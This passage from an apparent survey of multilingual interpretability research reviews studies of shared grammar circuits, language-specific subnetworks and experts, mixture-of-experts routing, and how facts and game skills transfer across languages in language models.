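The average correlation between conjugating languages was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the contrast and direction, and individual pairs of languages varied widely. The similarity extended beyond a few closely related languages. Across training snapshots of one BLOOM model, the similarity tended to rise, so the model did not start out with a common circuit.

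Minimal-pair recovery doesn't work for Swedish, because both prompts require "talar", so the contrast is always zero. For comparisons that included such languages, the researchers instead measured how much patching a head raised the logit of the correct word. In every model family, conjugating languages again resembled one another more than they resembled non-conjugating ones. The non-conjugating languages did not resemble one another much either. The paper plots these comparisons but doesn't give averages.

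The low similarity could occur even if Swedish doesn't have its own agreement circuit. If changing the subject hardly affects the logit of "talar", patching has almost nothing to restore, and the resulting map may be mostly noise, which would make it correlate poorly with any other map.

### Why English changes sides

English is the most informative case because it belongs to both groups. The verb changes from "I speak" to "he speaks" but stays the same in "you speak". In all six models, the English map was more like those of the conjugating languages when the verb had to change. The shift was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smaller in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

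Many of these heads matter in both Spanish and English when the verb must agree, but matter less in English when it needn't. Language alone can't explain this difference within English. Whether a head matters depends on the grammatical context, so calling these heads "Spanish" or "English" would be misleading.

The heads may still be active when the verb stays the same, because patching detects only heads that affect the output. A head could record who the subject is in every sentence, while later neurons use that information only when a verb ending depends on it. The gate, if there is one, would then be in the neurons, which Gidi and colleagues did not test.

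The 20 most important heads directed 29% of their attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages and 18% in non-conjugating ones. But these averages cover different sets of heads, so they don't show that any particular head attends less to the pronoun in Swedish. A better test would check whether the outputs of the heads that matter in Spanish still distinguish "jag" ("I") from "du" ("you") in Swedish.

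### Does the same location mean the same computation?

Gidi and colleagues argue that when two languages share a head, they use it for the same purpose. They compared the attention of heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages and found an average similarity of 0.93. However, they described each head's attention with only three numbers: the shares that go to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else. Most of the attention goes to everything else, so almost any two heads look alike. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which the researchers present as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

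*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) finds heads that respond to word order across languages, but whose average outputs are not similar from one language to another. A head can therefore perform the same function in several languages without using a common representation.

Conversely, the same computation can occur in different places. Zhang and colleagues found that an English-only model and a Chinese-only model had developed largely similar circuits for working out who receives an object, although the models share no weights. The location can also change within one model during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B carried almost all the agreement information early in training, but a head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000. In the models the paper studies, such changes often continue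 after the model's behavior has stabilized.

Some differences between maps will also be noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted agreement circuits using words of different frequencies. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of the same band. The correlation of 0.59 between languages would therefore be easier to interpret next to the correlation between two prompt samples in one language. If the correlation within one language were only 0.65, the languages would share nearly everything the method can detect.

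The choice of prompts may raise the correlation. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly and verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, which excluded pairs such as "conozco" and "conoces" ("know"). These filters make the patching cleaner, but they favor regular verbs and leave out the failures, where languages might differ most. The prompts also look like grammar exercises, and ordinary sentences may work differently. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found two agreement mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence, so a single template could miss one of them.

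### Moving a direction from one language to another

Comparing what the components represent is a stronger test than comparing where they are. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this in fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Besides number agreement, they tested pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and sentences with a missing object ("I know what she saw"). Not every language has all three constructions. The number test worked as follows:

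1. They took pairs of English sentences that begin "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which continue with "is" and "are".
2. They trained a single direction in the residual stream, at a given layer and word, so that swapping only the part of the stream along it would change "is" to "are" or the reverse.
3. They kept the direction fixed and made the same swap in another language, such as between the Italian versions of "the man" and "the men".

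If b is the stream in the sentence being changed, s is the stream in the other sentence and a is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new stream is

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

If b · a is 2 and s · a is −1, the swap moves the stream by −3 along the direction and leaves everything else about the sentence unchanged. If the model stored Italian grammatical number elsewhere, a swap along the English direction would not affect the Italian verb.

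In all four models, the directions transferred to other languages, where they worked significantly better than in two controls. The first control tested them on the other constructions, and the second replaced the correct continuations with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give".

A trained direction might still capture something too narrow, such as the difference between "is" and "are". Kumon and Yanaka warn in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) that such methods can overfit and need testing on new material. Boguraev and colleagues therefore repeated the number test with "has" and "have", and the directions still transferred between languages. The evidence for missing objects is weaker, because transfer with new continuations was mostly not significantly better than in the unrelated-word control. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this partly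 to having only seven languages for this construction.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, for all three constructions and at every sentence position the researchers analyzed. They measured similarity with a database of syntactic properties such as word order. Language family alone did not explain the pattern. Neither did model size, although the researchers had expected small models to share more because they have less capacity.

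Grammar may not be the only cause, because languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words. But shared tokens can't explain everything, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. In mGPT, the only model with public training data, some languages acted as hubs, with directions transferring well both to and from them. These tended to be the languages most similar to the rest of the sample. The amount of training data was a less consistent predictor. With only 7 to 13 languages per construction, these correlations are tentative.

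Successful transfer shows that later layers respond to the same signal in both languages, but not whether the model computes that signal in the same way or how it turns the signal into an Italian verb.

### Many shared features, few shared dimensions

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how much grammar is shared. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained probes to recognize properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, then found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For some properties, up to half of these features were shared across languages. The overlap was about as high in Llama, whose training data was mostly English, as in the multilingual Aya.

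Ablating every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 67%, so a small number of features accounted for most of the drop. But the researchers did not compare this with ablating language-specific features. They also trained the autoencoders on mostly English text, so the autoencoders had little opportunity to learn features useful only in, say, Finnish.

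Brinkmann and colleagues also changed these features one at a time during translation to test whether the model uses them. Activating a past-tense feature turned "is showing" into "showed" in an English translation from Turkish. In tests with English, French and German, such changes often altered the intended grammatical property and rarely affected the others tested. But some failed, and many required activations well above those that occur naturally.

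Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found much less sharing. They selected the 1% of residual stream dimensions in Gemma-3-4B that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The sets for agreement in Russian and English shared 10% of their dimensions on average, and the sets for Chinese and English shared 2%, compared with the 1% expected by chance. The Chinese tests covered pronouns and the matching of nouns with classifiers (words used in counting), not verbs, which makes the low overlap with English less surprising.

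When Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared only subject–verb number agreement, the overlap ranged from zero between Tamil and Breton to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Across 57 languages, overlap rose with syntactic similarity, as transfer did in Boguraev and colleagues' experiment.

The languages could share a signal for grammatical number despite the low overlaps. A direction can spread over thousands of dimensions, each of which also carries other information. Two languages could use the same direction and still have different dimensions in their top 1%, because the other information differs. The overlap of individual dimensions is therefore a poor measure of how much grammar two languages share.

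### Can a sentence in one language change grammar in another?

If languages share grammatical machinery, a sentence in one should be able to influence grammatical choices in another. Psychologists test this in bilingual people with crosslinguistic priming, in which a sentence in one language affects how people handle the next sentence in another. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to small GPT-2 models. Each model learned English and one of 15 other languages. Some learned both from the start, while others began English after a quarter, half or three-quarters of training.

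The models had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 English minimal pairs. In the primed condition, a translation of the grammatical sentence came first. Primes in languages with syntax similar to English, such as German, French and Spanish, tended to correct more mistakes and cause fewer new ones. Primes in Japanese, Korean and Thai tended to correct fewer and cause more. The languages diverged only after the sixth of twelve layers.

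The controls showed that sentence structure alone was not enough to cause the effect. An unrelated sentence with the same kind of grammar worked about as badly as one with a different kind, so the prime had to have the same meaning. A translation with its words in random order corrected about as many mistakes as a normal translation but caused many more new ones, so word order mattered too, though perhaps only because the scrambled text disrupted the model's processing.

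Issam and colleagues also located and ablated units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical English. When a prime preceded the English sentence, attention units became more important in models whose first language was syntactically close to English, but MLP neurons showed no such pattern. Attention had to be involved because only attention can carry information from the prime to the English sentence, so the link with syntactic distance is the more informative result.

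The prime also changed which units the researchers found. The grammar units were concentrated in layers 5 to 7 without a prime, but most were in layers 10 and 11 when a prime preceded the same English sentences. Even within one language and one model, the units that respond to grammar depend on the preceding text.

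## Can a multilingual model be split into one subnetwork per language?

If a multilingual model had a separate module for each language, researchers could delete everything outside the French module and still have a working French model. To look for such modules, they use a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight or unit. Multiplying by the mask deletes everything marked zero and leaves a subnetwork.

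The early studies used mBERT and XLM-R, two models that fill in missing words instead of writing text. Both are far smaller than current models, and researchers had to train them further for each task, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Pruning a model for each language

Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, pruned mBERT for 11 languages and three tasks: predicting missing words, finding names, and XNLI. For each language and task, they followed four steps:

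1. Train the pretrained model on the task in that language.
2. Remove the 10% of its weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values.
4. Repeat until the desired share is gone, which takes five rounds for half the weights.

They then retrained the pruned network and compared it with the full model. For every language and task, they found subnetworks that performed about as well.

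Foroutan and colleagues compared languages by measuring the Jaccard overlap between masks that each keep half the weights. Two random masks of this kind share 25% of the weights and together cover 75%, so their overlap, the ratio of the two, is 0.33. Two masks for the same language, from training runs with different random seeds, had an overlap of 0.92 to 0.99. Masks for different languages overlapped much less, but Foroutan and colleagues still consider the overlap high.

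Some of this overlap may have little to do with language. Brief training probably changes most weights only slightly, so a weight that was near zero in the pretrained model will be pruned whatever the language. The name-finding task had the highest overlap, but none of its masks worked fully in another language.

In the more direct transfer test, the researchers took the mask for one language, reset the weights and trained the subnetwork on another language. On XNLI, the English and French masks worked for every other language tested. On name-finding, most languages kept about 98% of the performance they had with their own masks. On predicting missing words, no mask transferred fully, perhaps because that task requires the vocabulary of a particular language. Transfer was considerably worse when the masks removed 80% of the weights instead of 50%. Foroutan and colleagues infer that heavier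 pruning removes shared parts to keep language-specific ones, but a smaller network also has less capacity to learn anything new. Since they retrained every subnetwork, successful transfer shows that a subnetwork can learn the second language, but not that the original model used those weights for that language.

### Which examples does a subnetwork learn from?

Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, pruned whole attention heads from XLM-R. They asked whether a Korean subnetwork, for example, relies more on what it learned from Korean examples than the full model does.

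They trained the model on 2,000 examples in each of five languages. For every test sentence, they estimated the influence of each training example:

influence = sum over training epochs of the similarity between the two examples' gradients

A gradient is the direction in which the weights should change to reduce the loss on an example. If two gradients point the same way, learning from one example also helps with the other. The researchers took the 100 most helpful training examples for each test sentence and counted how many were in the same language as that sentence. If language made no difference, the count would be about 20.

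Using a language's own subnetwork mostly raised this count by 1 to 8. On product reviews, the German count rose only from 33 to 35, while the number of English examples that helped with German rose from 17 to 24. On XNLI, the German and Russian subnetworks overlapped completely with the English one, so these results are weak evidence of separation.

Choenni and colleagues also trained the model so that each language updated only its own subnetwork. Accuracy at recognizing paraphrases rose from 74.8% to 78.4%, but the Korean subnetwork relied less on Korean examples than before. When they chose the subnetworks at random, 97% of the most helpful examples for English were in English, but accuracy across languages was only about 56% on a task with two possible answers. Training can make almost any subnetwork specialize in a language, but in these experiments more specialized subnetworks tended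 to perform worse.

### Lesions in the core and in single languages

In the 2026 study that made Qwen2.5-7B useless by zeroing 1% of its parameters, Cui and colleagues started by training six models separately on English, Chinese and French novels. They scored every weight for each language:

importance = size of the weight × sum of the sizes of its gradients during training

The shared core is the 1% of weights whose three scores have the highest sum. To find the French-specific set, the researchers converted the scores to percentile ranks, subtracted the higher of each weight's English and Chinese ranks from its French rank, and took the top 1%.

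The core, as defined, can include weights that matter in only one language, because scores of 9, 0 and 0 have the same sum as scores of 3, 3 and 3. The French-specific set can include weights that are only moderately important for French, because a weight at the 70th percentile for French and the 10th for the other languages gets a French-specific score of 0.60, while one at the 99th percentile for French and the 60th for the others gets only 0.39. Including such moderately important weights would by itself make language-specific lesions milder than core lesions, which is what Cui and colleagues found.

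Cui and colleagues also tested how well the lesioned models predict brain activity. They used an existing dataset of brain scans from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a linear model that predicts activity from the language model's last-layer representations of the story, then correlated its predictions with held-out recordings. Lesions in the core reduced the average correlation by 60%. Language-specific lesions had smaller effects, which were largest in listeners who spoke the matching language. English and French lesions also affected each other's listeners more than they affected Chinese listeners.

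The result for the core is hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer predict text is unlikely to predict anything else well. Cui and colleagues compared it with random lesions, which shows that removing a random 1% of the weights is not enough to produce the effect. They acknowledge that a better control would compare lesions that do equal damage to the model's language ability. The matched effects are more informative. The French-specific weights could partly reflect the content of *Les Misérables*, since each language used a different novel, but that is unlikely to explain an effect on French listeners, because everyone heard the same story.

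### Training only one language's neurons

If a subnetwork belongs to one language, training it should improve the model's performance in that language without harming its performance in others. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* tested this in 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. The researchers used LAPE to choose each language's neurons, then trained only those neurons' weights on up to 100 million tokens of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, these weights ranged from 0.18% of the model for Georgian to 0.92% for Welsh.

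The table compares this with other ways of training Llama. Translation is the average score on four tests, and understanding is the average accuracy on a reading test and a topic test. The general benchmarks are in English. IA³ learns only scaling factors for existing activations.

| What they trained | Translation | Understanding | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 53.7 | 63.1 |
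| Whole model | 9.8 | 16.2 | 25.5 |
| All MLP blocks | 18.0 | 30.0 | 38.6 |
| LoRA | 20.7 | 45.0 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 19.2 | 53.3 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 22.1 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| LAPE neurons | 22.4 | 55.9 | 63.0 |

Training the LAPE neurons gave the best results in the target languages, but training random neurons improved translation nearly as much. The main advantage of the LAPE neurons was that training them caused almost no loss on the general benchmarks. Results were similar in Aya Expanse 8B, whose average score in Maltese rose from 23.0 to 44.5 with LAPE neurons and to 43.8 with random ones. The model can apparently learn a language with many different sets of neurons.

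Some of the damage may come from the model losing the ability to answer in the required format. After the whole model was trained, its accuracy on the reading test was 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The random neurons are also an imperfect control, because the researchers spread them evenly across layers instead of matching the layers of the LAPE neurons. The general benchmarks are all in English, so they don't measure whether training the Maltese neurons made the model worse at Italian. Results varied by language. Llama got slightly worse at Georgian, and random neurons beat LAPE neurons for Macedonian.

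The researchers trained the language neurons on text in the target language, unlike Mondal and colleagues, who had seen no benefit from training such neurons. Training mostly changed the weights that determine what a neuron adds to the residual stream, especially in later layers. The weights that determine when it fires changed much less. The neurons therefore seem to have kept their selectivity while changing what they add to the residual stream.

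### Gates built into the model

In all the models discussed so far, every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel MLP blocks in a layer, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. The router is a gate in the strict sense because the experts it doesn't choose don't run, but the design doesn't require it to choose them by language.

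Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe the calculation. If h is the token's vector and W is the router's weight matrix, then

logits = W h

The router keeps the K experts with the highest logits and applies a softmax to those logits to get weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

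Suppose there are four experts, K is 2, and the logits are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weights | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| C's logit raised by 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A blocked | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |

A small change to one logit switches B off and gives C 40% of the output. When A is blocked, C fills the free slot. Blocking an expert therefore tests whether the others can replace it, whereas zeroing a neuron leaves nothing in its place.

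### Does the router sort text by language?

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran translations of the same sentences through four models. It averaged the router's weights over each sentence and measured how far each average diverged from that of the English version.

Routing divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in between, much like the pattern of sharing in ordinary models. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE, whose training data was almost all English, only a few languages such as French and Chinese showed it. Mathematical and medical texts tended to diverge from general text most in the middle layers, so routing there seems to depend more on subject matter than on language.

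The models also did better on a reading test in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B. For Bambara, which the models hardly understand, divergence stayed high in every layer. But either could cause the other. Different routing might prevent the model from using what it has learned, or a model that can't understand a sentence might be unable to route it by meaning.

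Training on a more even mix of languages does not necessarily separate them within the model. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens, divided evenly among seven languages. The model spread non-English text over more experts, and routing diverged between languages mainly in the final layers. The researchers had expected routing to become more specific to each language.

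Even there, the router may be responding to tokens. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their token vocabulary, and the model routes them similarly. English and Dutch are related but share only 9%, and the model routes them differently. Across all pairs of languages, vocabulary overlap predicted similar routing better than language family, syntax or geography did.

### Experts used often and experts needed

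Chen and colleagues looked for experts exclusive to one language in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they calculated

share for language L = how often L's tokens use the expert / sum of this frequency over all languages

An expert is exclusive to a language if that language's share exceeds a threshold. Exclusive experts were most common in the early and late layers. English and Chinese, the main training languages, had the most. Bengali and Swahili, which have little training data, had fewer, and well-resourced languages such as French and German had very few.

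This differs from the neuron counts, in which English usually had the fewest. The difference may come from training, where developers often penalize a model for using its experts unevenly, so a model trained mostly on English has to spread English text over many experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found that English tokens use a wider range of experts than tokens in other languages. As with LAPE, the choice of languages also affects the result. French, Spanish and German can use the same experts, which lowers each one's share, while Bengali and Swahili have no close relatives in the comparison.

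Chen and colleagues then blocked each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers and gave the model math problems in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of answers in the right language.

| Language | Correct, none blocked | Correct, early blocked | Correct, middle blocked | Correct, late blocked | Right language, none blocked | Right language, late blocked |
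|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Experts that are used often for a language are not always necessary, and English is the clearest example. It is among the languages with the most exclusive experts, yet blocking them had almost no effect, so other experts must be able to do the same work. Without the late French experts, the model solved as many problems as before but gave almost none of its answers in French, so these experts are necessary only for writing in French. The early Swahili experts were necessary for solving the problems. According to Chen and colleagues, the model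 often misread the question without them.

Blocking one language's exclusive experts in the early layers lowered average accuracy in the other seven languages by only 0.4 to 2.7 points. This suggests that the experts are language-specific, but the test itself produces some of the difference between languages. French text rarely uses the Swahili experts, so blocking them can hardly affect French. A stronger control would block shared experts that Swahili uses equally often. If that lowered Swahili accuracy as much, Swahili would need its exclusive experts no more than the shared ones. The weak effect in the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because those layers have fewer exclusive experts to block.

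### Steering the router

Blocking experts can show which ones a model needs for a language, but not whether the model would handle that language better if it used others. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that three models use more often for English math problems than for general English text. They then made the router favor these experts in the middle layers when the problems were in other languages.

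| Model | Math, normal | Math, steered | Medicine, normal | Medicine, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

The same method, with experts for medical text, also helped on medical questions. The gains were small, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, but the average score rose in all six tests. Results varied more for individual languages, with GPT-OSS-20B gaining 9.6 points in Swahili math and Qwen3 losing 4.4 points in Thai.

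Steering slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy. Activating experts that specialize in non-English text in the first and last layers as well tended to cancel the gains from steering in the middle layers. Suppressing many such experts in the middle layers did little harm, whereas suppressing the math or medicine experts there caused a large drop in accuracy. So in these layers, too, the model often doesn't depend on the experts it uses more for other languages.

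Bandarkar and colleagues found no expert that specialized in both a task and non-English text, and they take this as strong evidence that the model separates language from other skills. But only 9 to 22 middle-layer experts per model qualified as math experts in the steering tests, and two unrelated sets that small could easily have no members in common.

Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3's middle layers toward shared experts associated with English. Average accuracy on math problems in six languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Most of the gain came from Swahili, which rose 7.2 points, while the other five languages rose 0.8 points on average. Steering toward experts associated with Chinese raised the six-language average by 0.7 points. The researchers conclude that steering works best between similar languages, but German, the closest relative of English among the six, gained nothing from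 English steering.

Khandelwal and colleagues adapted their multilingual version of OLMoE to six new languages, each similar to one the model already covered (Marathi is similar to Hindi, for example, and Slovak to Czech). In the last two layers, they trained only the experts most specific to the already covered language. They then tested the model on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

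| Experts trained in the last two layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9% |
| Random | 73.8% |
| Language-specific | 78.7% |
| A larger language-specific set | 77.7% |
| Language-specific and shared | 83.6% |
| All | 84.6% |

Training the language-specific experts alone improved accuracy by less than 2 points, and training more of them didn't help. When five widely used experts per layer were trained as well, accuracy came within a point of the result from training every expert in those layers. So for learning a related language, the experts most specific to the known language were much less useful without the ones it shares with other languages.

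## Do facts and skills work only in the language they were learned in?

Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A language model might get this right when asked in German but wrong when asked in Japanese. A gate could cause this difference by making the fact available only while the model's German signal is on. But both right and wrong answers in Japanese can have several causes.

| State of the fact | Answer in German | Answer in Japanese | Japanese answer after removing the parts that produce the German one |
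|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | wrong | wrong | – |
| Stored twice | right | right | still right |
| Shared | right | right | wrong |
| Present but not reached | right | wrong | – |

Even the last row doesn't imply a gate. Brad Pitt's name has different characters in Japanese, and if the early layers don't connect those tokens with the actor, the later layers won't retrieve the fact. Or the model may retrieve the dubbing actor's name but fail to spell it in Japanese.

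### Facts from one language's Wikipedia

The dubbing question comes from *ECLeKTic*, in which Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model had probably seen in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. This produced 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

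Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 German questions correctly in German, and 39 of those 60 correctly in Japanese too. Its overall success is 39/100, or 39%, and its transfer score is 39/60, or 65%. We calculated the first column below by dividing overall success by the transfer score, which gives the share of questions the model could answer in their source language.

| Model | Right in source language | Overall success | Transfer |
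|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The small models' main problem was that they didn't know the facts. Qwen 2.5 7B couldn't answer 88% of the questions even in the language of the article. The large models knew more than half of the facts but couldn't recall about a third of those when asked in another language. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better, though size alone may not help much. Within the Qwen 2.5 series, transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then by only about 7 points as model size increased another fivefold. Overall success kept rising, mostly because the bigger models knew more facts in the source language.

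Transfer was much higher between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian, based on only 16 German questions). Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but facts transferred between it and them about as often as they did among the European languages. Names may explain part of this, since "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same in German and Indonesian but not in Japanese. Facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time. This difference points to trouble with understanding the Hindi question or writing the Hindi answer.

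To see whether the missing facts were really missing, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints.

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The title of the source article | 47.4% | 75.8% |
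| The source text | 94.3% | 96.0% |

Naming the language doesn't reveal the answer, so the model had learned at least some of the facts but failed to recall them. The title is weaker evidence because it can contain the answer, as it would for Tobias Meister. When given the text, the model nearly always succeeded, so most failures happened because it couldn't recall the fact, not because it couldn't read one language and answer in another.

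All this assumes that a fact with no Japanese Wikipedia article was also rare in Japanese training text. If that text did include the fact, the model may have stored it twice, and the benchmark would count that as transfer.

### Mixed-language questions and invented facts

A model that passes a French version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, may have learned the material from French text, so its score doesn't show that knowledge transfers between languages. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, therefore mixed languages within a question. When the question and its four options were in different languages, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.82% to 68.61%. They found drops in all 15 models they tested and call this a crosslingual knowledge barrier.

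The models evidently tend to avoid options that aren't in English, and this tendency, rather than a failure to carry knowledge between languages, may explain much of the drop. They did worst when only the right option was in a foreign language, and did better than on the all-English version when only a wrong option was. If the question and the four options are each in a different one of five languages, the English part is a wrong option 60% of the time and the right option only 20% of the time, so avoiding foreign options is enough to lower the score. Translating all four options and leaving the question in English removes this problem, because no option stands out. The models did better on that version than on fully translated questions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge couldn't cross between languages.

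Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models in English on facts about 200 authors invented by GPT-4, so the models could not have already stored these facts in any language. The models still answered best in English. This doesn't show that these facts were especially hard to use in other languages, because the same models had also scored highest in English before the fine-tuning.

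Further training on mixed-language text narrowed the gaps, even when the text was unrelated to the test. Such text probably did not supply the missing facts, so this result again suggests that some of them were already stored but not retrieved.

Models can still recall much of what they learned in one language when prompted in another. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) reports that private details memorized in English also appeared in responses to prompts in other languages.

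### The same game in eight languages

A skill is harder to test than a fact, because translating an exam changes its wording and sometimes its difficulty. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had models play text-based games against themselves, with each side reading the rules and game state in a different language. The boards, cards and legal moves stayed the same. They tested three models with about 4 billion parameters on six games in eight languages, with 400 games for each language pairing and order of play.

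For any two languages, the margin is wins minus losses, divided by the number of games. It runs from −1 to 1 and should be near zero if the skill doesn't depend on language. For each model, the table shows the average margin of its best language minus that of its worst, so the largest possible value is 2.

| Game | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops) | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
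| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak (connecting a path) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

English was the strongest language on average in every model, and Hebrew was among the weakest. Some of the gap may come from illegal moves rather than strategy, since a model that fails to correct one loses at once. Some of it is general weakness in a language, since average margins correlated with scores on a multilingual version of MMLU at 0.73 to 0.92, though across only eight languages. Because the model plays against itself, a small gap can mean that it plays equally badly in every language.

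Nim is the most useful case because it has a complete solution. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and the winning strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two objects from the first pile leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every column has an even number.

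In Arabic and Hebrew, Qwen and Ministral mentioned this strategy far less often, made the best first move less often and won less. Most of the remaining mentions came from the few games in which the model switched to Latin script while reasoning. The models therefore knew the strategy, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a model failing to use a skill it has.

Cheng and colleagues also changed the reasoning language on purpose. Gemma's worst language for tic-tac-toe was German, with an average margin of −0.22. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to 0.20, close to the 0.25 it reached entirely in English. That is a recovery of (0.20 + 0.22) / (0.25 + 0.22), or 89%. In SimpleTak the same change recovered 60%. Reasoning in Spanish recovered only 17% and 12%, so getting away from German wasn't enough. (In Kuhn poker the recovery was 49% at best, but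 of a gap of only 0.05.)

English could be a gate for these skills, but a model could also depend on English without one. Explanations of Nim are probably far more common in English, so a model may have learned the strategy partly as a chain of English phrases, each of which makes the next more likely. Such a chain needs English words to start, but it doesn't need a component that checks which language is in use.

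### Neurons for relations and concepts

Removing components from a model can show whether two languages share a stored fact or each have their own copy, which behavior alone can't show. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. They used English prompts, scored neurons by average precision, as Kojima and colleagues had for languages, and kept the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each of 12 relations. By their count, 3,000 is about 0.4% of the MLP units in Llama-2 7B. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers, whereas Kojima's team had found language-specific neurons in the first and last layers.

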